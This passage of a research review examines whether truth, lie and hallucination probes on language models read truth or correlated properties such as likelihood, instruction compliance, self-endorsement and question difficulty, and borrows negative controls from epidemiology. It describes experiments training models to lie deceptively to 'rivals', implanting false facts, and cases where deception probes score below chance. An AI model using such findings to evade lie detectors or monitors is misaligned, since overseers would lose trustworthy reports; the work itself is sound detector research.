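Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so the decline isn't simply a failure to transfer. They conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data. Some of the changes may also have destroyed information, since a misspelt name can be hard to identify. Familiarity can't fully explain the decline, because translation lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity.

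Negation did not hurt the probes' performance in this study, unlike in Levinstein and Herrmann's, because Haller and colleagues also trained their probes on negated statements. A probe can therefore use the activations to separate true from false negated statements, even when one trained only on plain statements fails.

### Moving a probe between formats

A truth probe trained on one format can also work on another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied whether models believe false facts that researchers train into them. They trained truth probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for 200 multiple-choice questions in chat format, with a true or false answer attached. They report that these probes also worked well on datasets of simple true and false statements, which have no answer options or chat layout.

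A later experiment in the same study shows how the wording of purpose-written text can affect a probe indirectly. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on invented documents, then trained probes to tell true facts from false ones. One probe used features for how normal or statistically typical a text is. The invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe used this difference. If so, it could identify an implanted fact without detecting whether the model represented that fact as true.

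The choice of dataset may matter more than the style of the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions and found that changing the register, such as from formal to informal wording, left the direction that separates true from false largely intact. Switching to a different question set did much more damage, even when both sets came from similar kinds of exams. The paper also cites earlier work in which probes trained on long answers transferred to short ones, but not vice versa.

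Formats also differ in how often a guess is right. For example, a guess is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than on an open-ended one. Changing the format can therefore change a model's error rate as well as its activations. A fair test would use the same facts in every format, train the probe on one format and report its AUROC separately for each of the others.

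## Do truth probes read truth, or something that usually goes with it?

Even if true and false answers have the same length, style and format, they can differ in ways other than truth. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, and they tend to link related things, such as Paris and France. A model usually gives true answers when it follows its instructions, and usually endorses them when asked. A probe that has learned one of these properties instead of truth can work on new topics and formats, and fail only where the property doesn't match truth.

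### Negation tests since 2023

In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes that had seen few negated sentences in training did worse than guessing on negated facts. The researchers then added the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose from 37–41% to 53–60%, depending on the layer, which is still poor for a two-way choice.

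They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give the two sentences confident probabilities, p₁ and p₂, that add up to one:

loss = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

A probe that reads truth has a low loss, but so does one that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it. On the model's last layer, the trained probe's average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

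Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to the training data. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions, and their classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements.

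*Probing the Geometry of Truth* instead attributed probe failures to the models. It trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, so even a weak detector could pass.

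Results also depend on which layer the probe uses. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated new sentences like these almost perfectly. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layers 12 and 13 of this model, so its two failures on the model may partly reflect the choice of layer. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of an older, 60-layer model, so early layers can't explain their result.

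### Labels that agree on every training example

An AUROC near 0 is stranger than one near 0.5, because it means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. We would expect this if the probe had learned whether a sentence matches a city with its own country.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Does it pair the city with its own country? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
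| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |

On sentences like the first two, both questions have the same answer. A researcher who trains a probe on such sentences will therefore use the same labels, and get the same weights, whichever question they have in mind. Testing on held-out sentences of the same kind can't show which property the probe learned, and training on more of them doesn't help. Stratifying doesn't help either, because the sentences that pair a city with its country are all true and the others are all false, so no stratum contains both true and false sentences.

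Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing. If two labels agree throughout training and are opposites in a later test, the probe's two AUROCs on that test are linked:

AUROC for the second label = 1 − AUROC for the first

A probe that scores 0.02 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.98 as a detector of the other property. If the probe reads that property instead of truth, it could score below chance on a deceptive model that still represents the truth. Researchers have sometimes taken such scores as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

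### Allies and rivals

Jayabahu tested this in a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the true bit and the prescribed answer agree for allies and differ for rivals. The model replies with a letter whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

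Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for lying on rival trials until it lied on every one in the evaluation, and repeated the training three times. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes fitted to a mixture of ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations.

The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Even the first probe's scores contained the information, since reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.994. But the reversed scores would rank ally trials wrongly, whereas mixed training is meant to produce one score that works on both kinds of trial. Jayabahu did not keep the AUROCs on held-out ally trials, which are needed to check whether it did.

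When two properties are aliased, a probe could follow either one. In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions for dealing with rivals, worded in 14 different ways. Probes fitted separately to the ally trials under each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under a fifteenth wording and reused for the other 14, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one wording, the probe fitted to that wording and the reused probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

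Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probes may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, it was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, no model in this version reliably deceived rivals.

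A model also doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it, and such use is Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth condition for a belief. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### How probable the sentence is

Models are trained to predict text, so their activations are likely to reflect how probable a sentence is. In an early study of this, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built a set of nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. A probe trained on these texts learns likelihood independently of truth, so researchers can compare it with a truth probe.

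Negated statements, such as those of the form "The city of X is not in Y", provide another check because the true ones are often improbable text. A comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports the correlation between truth and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to each statement. It was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. Truth probes often still worked on these sets, so they can't have relied on likelihood alone.

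### Lie detectors and role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests existing probes against several of these correlates. Three models answered questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant says it was real and the "staunch conspiracy theorist" says it was filmed on a set. The final dataset has 8,916 answers. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an assistant, so the model has shown that it can give the right answer. That is often not the case with hallucinations.

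In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone is enough to identify which answers are lies. Likelihood is also a strong clue, because the honest answer had the higher average log-probability in 83% of pairs. In the second test, both answers follow the character's prompt, so the honest answer is out of character and tends to be less probable.

Three further tests each set one property against truth:

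- **Likelihood.** The conversation is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and the model comes to expect them.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. Other examples demand parentheses and reverse the brackets.

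These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that every honest answer ranks above every lie.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
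| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes, counting one that the researchers adapted to chats, scored below chance on compliance. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on two of the other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to treat dishonesty as a breach of their instructions, so a probe trained to find dishonesty may respond to any breach.

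An answer in the wrong brackets is probably also unlikely, so the compliance test doesn't fully separate compliance from likelihood. But the probes trained on statements and on "Did you lie?" both scored 1.000 on the likelihood test, so likelihood alone poorly explains their scores of 0.105 and 0.141 on the compliance test. The statement probe may have passed the likelihood test because its training data included negated sentences about cities and Spanish words, for which truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. The likelihood test also has a weakness. Its prompts state the right answer to each question, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches.

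The new probe was trained on plain and negated statements, plus questions where the prompt orders a wrong answer. One prompt tells the model always to say "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled as the honest answer, although the model gives "No" more than 99% of the probability. Because these examples separate truth from both compliance and likelihood, the researchers were not surprised by the probe's perfect scores on those tests. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence that it reads truth, because the training data contained no such characters. Across three models, its average was at least 0.900 on both tests with characters.

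Other correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions lost almost half its AUROC when the prompts were the same. The same problem could affect other tests in which a prompt asks the model to lie. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that across 31 models, all four detectors in Cooney's study were better at detecting such lies in more capable models. Part of that improvement could come from detecting the request to lie. According to Jayabahu, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among about 2,000 deception probes to the pair of prompts used in training.

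### Whether the model endorses its own answer

A model's opinion of its answer is harder to separate from truth, since the two usually agree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where they don't. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters each answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu chose one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair if the model was at least 70% sure of both judgements. This gives four groups:

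- A: correct and endorsed
- B: correct and rejected
- C: wrong and endorsed
- D: wrong and rejected.

A probe should rank B above C if it reads correctness, and C above B if it reads the model's opinion. Lu built a standard probe from activations at the last token of each answer, before the model was asked for its opinion, by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Trained on one subject and tested on the other, the probe ranked C above B in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so it followed the model's opinion even though its training labels recorded only correctness.

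Lu then estimated a direction for each property. Writing A, B, C and D for the groups' average activations,

opinion = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The opinion and correctness directions add up to A − D, so a probe trained only on cases where opinion and correctness agree contains both. On the conflicting cases in the other subject, the opinion direction predicted endorsement with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441. The gap remained after Lu adjusted for answer length and likelihood. The same pattern held on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

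If the activations lacked a transferable correctness signal, the second direction should score about 0.5. Its lower scores may come from the yes-or-no grouping, which doesn't separate answers by how sure the model is. Among endorsed answers, the model may be surer of the correct ones, and among rejected answers, it may doubt the correct ones less. A − C and B − D would then still contain some of the model's opinion and would favour the endorsed answers in C over the rejected ones in B.

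The test also relies on cases chosen because the model's confident opinion was wrong, and it doesn't measure how common such cases are. A probe that follows the model's opinion could still have a high AUROC on ordinary answers. The opinion may even be a mediator, if an error lowers the model's confidence in its answer and the probe detects the change. But a probe that follows the model's opinion will miss errors the model judges to be correct, and an operator might learn as much by asking the model directly.

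### Associations that the model learned

In the experiments above, the detector learned a property other than truth. The model being checked can also learn a misleading association from its training data, which leads it to make confident errors that even a well-trained detector may miss.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted such associations in small language models. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and trained the models on texts about half of them. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. To test detectors, they created people the models had never seen by changing the middle names of people in the training data, then asked the models where these new people were born. The detectors had to separate these answers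 from answers about the original people.

Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0. As ρ rose towards 0.9, detection by perplexity, two entropy scores, an attention score and a linear probe got much worse. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones.

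The experiment counts every answer about an unseen person as a hallucination. Yet when ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname would be right at least 90% of the time for new people generated by the same rule. High confidence is then reasonable, and the detectors miss that the model is guessing. Wang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a predictor that generalises well becomes confident about new cases wherever a pattern holds 99% of the time, even if it has also memorised every training example. A confidence threshold then can't separate guesses from memorised answers, but nearly all of the guesses are right.

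Real associations can be less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe a model that was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They measured the association between two terms as the share of Wikipedia articles mentioning at least one of them that mention both. For "computer scientist", this was 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one.

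On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, models including GPT-5 gave more confident and more consistent answers when the terms in the question and answer often appeared together. For two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters, every detector did worse as this co-occurrence increased, and most were barely better than chance in the highest fifth. Co-occurrence is only a rough proxy, because terms also appear together when the answer is correct.

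Adding examples that separate truth from its correlates can change what a probe reads, as it did in the ally game and for the role-playing characters, but it can't restore a difference that the model's activations no longer contain. In the surname experiment, the linear probe declined along with the confidence scores, which suggests that the model's activations for known and unknown people had become harder to tell apart.

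## What can a negative control reveal about a detector?

Stratification and purpose-built test sets deal only with correlates that a researcher has thought of. Question difficulty is hard to measure, and other correlates may still be unknown. Epidemiologists have the same problem with general health, which affects both who gets a treatment and who dies. One of their tools is the negative control, in which they repeat the analysis in a setting where the supposed cause cannot have an effect. Any association that appears there must come from something else.

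### Deaths before the influenza season

Many studies found that older people who had an influenza vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season than those who had not. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and made the same comparison before and after each season. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

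| Event | Before the season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death before the influenza season began, so healthier people must have been more likely to get the vaccine. This bias was large enough to explain the whole difference in risk between the groups during the season. Adjusting for diagnoses in the medical records moved the ratios further from 1, so it did not remove the bias.

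These figures don't show that the vaccine was useless. Dividing the ratio during the season by the ratio before it gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean vaccination raised the risk of death by 44%. More likely, the bias weakened over the year, as the ratio of 0.74 after the season suggests. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, caution against using a control to measure bias directly this way, because the bias in the main comparison may differ in size or even direction.

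### What makes a control valid

A negative-control outcome replaces the outcome of interest. The supposed cause must not affect it, and it must share the original outcome's biases. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, take these two conditions from the 2010 paper by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen that popularised the term in epidemiology. Death before the influenza season meets the first condition because there is little influenza then for the vaccine to prevent. It meets the second because frail people are more likely to die in any month and, apparently, less likely to get vaccinated.

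A negative-control exposure replaces the supposed cause instead. It must have the same confounders as the real exposure but no effect on the outcome. In the vaccine study, a routine eye test might work if healthier people are also more likely to have one.

Researchers can't confirm from the data that a negative control shares the right biases, so they have to argue that it does. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which gave a reason to expect shared biases.

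### Controls for a hallucination detector

A detector's score is supposed to depend on whether the answer is false. One way to test this is to replace every answer with the same meaningless string, such as "blick dorva", and score it after each original question. The new score is a negative-control outcome, because the original answer's falsehood can't affect it. If the new scores still predict which original answers were false, the detector must be responding to the question.

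This control can reveal that a detector depends on topic, difficulty or question type, even if none of them is measured. It tests the detector itself, whereas Seo and colleagues' question-only predictor is a separate classifier. Magata and Shimomura's answer-only audit tests for the opposite problem, cues in the answer.

The choice of string determines which biases the control shares. A single fixed string can't reveal a dependence on length, but strings matched to the length of the original answers could. However, if errors make answers longer, falsehood affects the control through length, which violates the first condition. Meaningless text might also push all scores close to their maximum, which would hide any dependence on the question.

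A related control changes the token that a probe reads. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on 7,227 trivia trials at four positions, including the third token of the question. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activations there contain nothing from the answer or the rest of the question. A probe that predicted errors from them would have to use something like the question's opening words.

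Researchers can also test whether a score predicts length or topic among correct answers only, where falsehood can't explain an association. But length is not a negative control here, since it may affect the score directly. The test measures a suspected dependence, much as Spisak's partial confounder test does, and can't reveal a correlate that nobody has measured.

### Predicting another model's errors

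Another check is whether the scores for one model's answers predict a second model's errors on the same questions. The second model's errors can't affect the first model's scores, but both models tend to fail on hard questions, so those errors are a negative-control exposure.

A good detector will predict some of these errors because the two models often fail on the same questions. Penning de Vries and Groenwold test a negative-control exposure by looking for an association that remains when they hold the real exposure fixed. A researcher can do the same here by using only the questions that the first model answered correctly.

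The following numbers are invented. Models A and B each answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and each gets 20 easy and 80 hard ones wrong. Within each group, their errors are independent. These are B's results on the 100 questions that A got right.

| Questions A got right | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 | 16 |
| Hard | 4 | 16 |

A score that depends only on difficulty, and is higher for hard questions, has an AUROC of 0.72 on B's answers. There are 32 × 68 = 2,176 pairs of a question B got wrong and one B got right. In 16 × 64 = 1,024 of them, B failed on a hard question and succeeded on an easy one, so the score ranks the pair correctly. In 16 × 4 = 64, B failed on an easy question and succeeded on a hard one, so the score ranks the pair incorrectly. The other 1,088 pairs are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is (1,024 + 544)/2,176 = 0.72.

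The next table compares this score with three detectors of A's errors. The flagging detector again flags 70% of A's false answers and 30% of its true ones, regardless of difficulty.

| Detector | A's errors | B's errors, all questions | B's errors where A was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Flagging detector | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty and flag combined | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
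| Perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Even the perfect detector predicts B's errors well above chance over all the questions. Only the last column distinguishes detectors that use difficulty from those that don't. That column doesn't measure what a detector can do beyond using difficulty, because the combined detector and the difficulty-only score both get 0.72, even though the combined detector is better at finding A's errors.

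*Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations as predictors of whether the model's answers were correct. On factual questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well for two of three models, and on mathematics other models' activations also worked as well as the model's own. On these full test sets, most of the information the probes used was therefore available without access to the model that made the errors.

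### Null and positive results

A null result can mean there is too little data. In the invented example, the control uses 32 questions that B got wrong and 68 it got right, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06. A true value of 0.60 could easily go unnoticed. B might also be weak in different subjects from A, and then its errors would not share the biases that matter.

The Finnish vaccine study *Spotlight influenza* used hospital admissions outside the influenza season as its negative control. If the confidence interval for the adjusted ratio included 1, the researchers considered remaining confounding unlikely. Penning de Vries and Groenwold reject the stronger inference that confounding is absent, because no finite sample can prove that an association is zero. A small bias in the negative control can also occur alongside a large bias in the main comparison.

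Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* shows why this matters for detectors. It describes an AUROC of 0.585 as near chance for a classifier that used 202 surface features to predict whether the model's second answer was correct. If the test used all 7,227 trials, the standard error would be about 0.01, so 0.585 would be a weak but real association.

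A positive result can also have several causes. Model A has probably learned less about hard topics, so more of its correct answers there are lucky guesses. A detector that identifies guesses would then predict model B's errors even if it had learned nothing about topics.

Restricting the analysis to A's correct answers can itself introduce bias. Suppose half the questions are yes-or-no and half are open-ended, and each model knows half the answers of each kind and guesses the rest. A's lucky guesses are then all on yes-or-no questions, while B fails more often on open-ended ones. A detector that recognised guesses perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.46 on the control, slightly below chance. If the detector also responded to difficulty, the two effects could cancel and produce a null result.

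Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that weaken an association, such as classification errors, and suggest using positive controls to detect them. For a hallucination detector, a positive control could be a correct answer with one name changed to a wrong one. If the detector's score doesn't rise after the change, a null result on a negative control provides little reassurance.

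### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Randomly shuffling the labels, a common check on probes, is not a negative control in this sense because random labels share no biases with the real ones. In the earlier set of 200 invented answers, a score based only on length has an AUROC of 0.80 with the real labels and about 0.50 with shuffled ones. The flagging detector drops from 0.70 to about 0.50. Both therefore pass the check, with a larger drop for the length-only score.

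The method has a different purpose. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. Their probes predicted grammatical properties such as part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might count as a noun wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They define selectivity as

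selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech labels, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Other researchers have questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" either always a noun or always a verb, which is trivial and unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe was 74.5% accurate on the control task, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on the real one. That gap was the smallest of any probe tested, which would make it the least selective, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. It therefore questions the assumption that a model's activations can't help with random labels.

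Shuffled labels are most useful for finding leaks between a hallucination detector's training and test data. Braun (2026) says in *Excess Separability* that above-chance performance on random labels usually points to a mistake in scaling or splitting the data. The check would be more sensitive if all the answers to a question got the same random label. A probe could then predict the labels by recognising the question if answers to it appeared in both the training and test sets, as they did in HARP's published code.

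A control can also shuffle labels in a way that preserves a chosen bias. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. The researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUROC gain of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

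Shuffling the training labels within length groups would test whether a detector relies on length. In the invented set, a classifier that uses both length and the flag has an AUROC of 0.86 when trained on the real labels. The AUROC would fall to 0.80 after training on the shuffled labels, because only length would still predict them. The difference of 0.06 is what the flag adds to length.

### The closest published tests

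A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that applies a test labelled a "negative control" to a hallucination detector. The closest work is on simulated people, admissions algorithms and leaked test questions.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, use negative-control outcomes for experiments in which language models play human participants. They give a model a short description, such as an age and sex, and expose the simulated person to one of two conditions. They then ask about traits that the condition couldn't change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the model is no longer simulating the same people. To measure this, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions of answers:

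TVD = ½ × Σ |P(trait | condition 1) − P(trait | condition 2)|

They found substantial differences for most models they tested. Sampling error alone makes this distance positive. With 30 trials per condition and a trait that half the simulated people have, it averages about 0.10 even if nothing changes.

In an experiment about book recommendations, demographic traits barely changed for some models, even though the estimated effect of the condition kept changing as the researchers specified more about each person. These traits were too insensitive to the bias to be good controls. More closely related questions, such as whether a person has heard of a book, can also be poor controls, because the conversation itself may affect the answer.

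In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended target better than an outcome it shouldn't predict. A researcher converts the algorithm's score into calibrated probabilities, separately for each outcome, and compares the prediction losses. The algorithm passes if the loss is significantly lower for the target, and any other result is inconclusive.

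A researcher could use the same test to compare falsehood with length. The flagging detector would pass given enough data, because its average log loss on the 200 invented answers is 0.61 for predicting falsehood and 0.66 for predicting whether an answer is long. The length-only score would not pass, because its loss is 0.50 for falsehood and zero for length. A detector that combined length with the flag would not pass either, because it could also predict length perfectly, even though it finds errors better than the flagging detector or the length-only score.

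Coston's main example is an algorithm that predicts law students' first-year grades. The test showed that the algorithm predicted academic outcomes better than it predicted gender. The test was inconclusive for race, even with a version of the algorithm trained to hide race, whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with it.

This may be because the dataset records 93% of the students as white. Predicting a 93% chance that each student is white gives a log loss of 0.25, while predicting a 50% chance that each student's grades are above the median gives 0.69. The loss for race can therefore be lower than the loss for grades even if the score contains no information about race. Coston says that calibrating each outcome separately prevents differences in base rates from affecting the comparison, but calibration doesn't remove this effect. In a test of a hallucination detector, the researcher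 should define "long" so that long answers are about as common as false ones.

Braun studied probes meant to detect whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training. The probe learns to separate suspect items from reference items that the model supposedly hasn't seen, so it can rely on any difference in wording between the two sets. On WikiMIA, where the sets come from different periods, a classifier with no access to the model was right about 86% of the time. Braun's method gives no verdict in such cases.

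The method corrects its main result with what is effectively a negative control. It splits the reference items by a surface feature so that the two halves differ in wording about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. The model has supposedly seen neither half, so memorisation can't explain a probe's success in separating them. Braun measures how this success changes from layer to layer and subtracts that change from the main result. In simulations where differences in wording were easier to detect in later layers, the correction cut the false positive rate from as much as 72% to 5%.

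The simulations also showed that subtracting a nuisance-only baseline from a probe's accuracy can be misleading. With no memorisation present, increasing the baseline's features from 96 to 1,200 lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%, because a classifier with more features is harder to fit. The probe then appeared to add information beyond the baseline, and false positives rose from 3% to 99%. Omitting a relevant variable from the baseline can also inflate the probe's apparent gain. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe's gain looked about three times as large when the baseline left out question difficulty.

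Braun then compared text from the Pile, a public training corpus, with text held out from it. None of the four tests, which covered two models and two kinds of text, was significant. Braun also tested known contamination, using 1.4-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained on a random part of a benchmark, repeated 7 or 50 times. Only one of the four tests on these models was significant (p = 0.0075), and it was for 7 copies rather than 50. The correction was an estimate, and it varied more than the results expected by chance. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745.

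The contaminated models served as a positive control, but the method didn't detect what they had memorised. Its four null results on the Pile are therefore weak evidence against memorisation. Braun concludes only that the method found no signal at its current sensitivity.

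## What signal remains after these variables are controlled?

Several researchers have controlled for nuisance variables and then measured how well a detector still works. Their controls range from adjusting for a single variable, such as length, to comparing two answers to the same question, which holds every property of the question fixed, including unmeasured ones.

### Confidence in the first token

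*The First Token Knows* scores an answer by how sure the model is of its first meaningful token. It takes the 100 most probable tokens at that point, rescales their probabilities p to add up to one, and computes

confidence = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −Σ p × log p

Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score's AUROC was 0.842 to 0.895 on PopQA and 0.727 to 0.794 on TriviaQA. That is about as good as comparing the meanings of ten sampled answers, or slightly better.

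Among answers with the same correctness label, the score had little relation to answer length on PopQA and some on TriviaQA. This doesn't measure how well the score finds errors among answers of equal length, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, Mistral's AUROC of 0.727 on TriviaQA corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between score and correctness. Holding length fixed lowers this to about 0.34, the largest drop among the six combinations of model and dataset, so length explains little of this detector's performance.

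That isn't surprising, because the model computes these probabilities before it writes the rest of the answer. The type of question is a bigger concern. A model that splits its probability evenly between two first tokens gets a confidence of 0.85, while one that splits it evenly among ten gets 0.50. Questions with many plausible answers therefore tend to get lower confidence, and a blind guess on them is also less likely to be right. The study grades one answer per question and has no question-only baseline, so topic and question type could account for much of the AUROC.

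### Invented details in tool calls

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied models that call software tools. If a user says only "I want to fly to Sydney" and the model chooses a date and books it, the date counts as a hallucination, even if it suits the user. Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small trained add-on that processes the tool call as the model writes it, then outputs a verdict such as "ungrounded: date". On 303 calls by Qwen3-4B, it detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.782 for a linear probe on the unmodified model.

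They then split the calls into four equal groups by length and looked separately at the longest tenth. The external judge in this table is another model of similar size that they trained on the same examples, but it reads only the text.

| Length in characters | Share hallucinated | Latent Critic | External judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
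| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 or more | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| 292 or more (31 calls) | 65% | 0.865 | 0.803 |

Length alone was a weak predictor, since ranking the calls by length group would give an AUROC of only about 0.59. The lower AUROC for the longest calls has a standard error of 0.08, so it could be due to chance. The Critic also did well at every level of two proxies for difficulty. Its AUROC ranged from 0.926 to 0.978 across levels of the number of required details, and from 0.959 to 0.982 across conversation lengths.

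The label in this table differs from the one used for the headline figure. The four shares average 58%, which matches the 35% of calls with invented details plus the 23% that used the wrong tool. The stratified figures therefore measure how well the Critic detects wrong tools as well as invented details.

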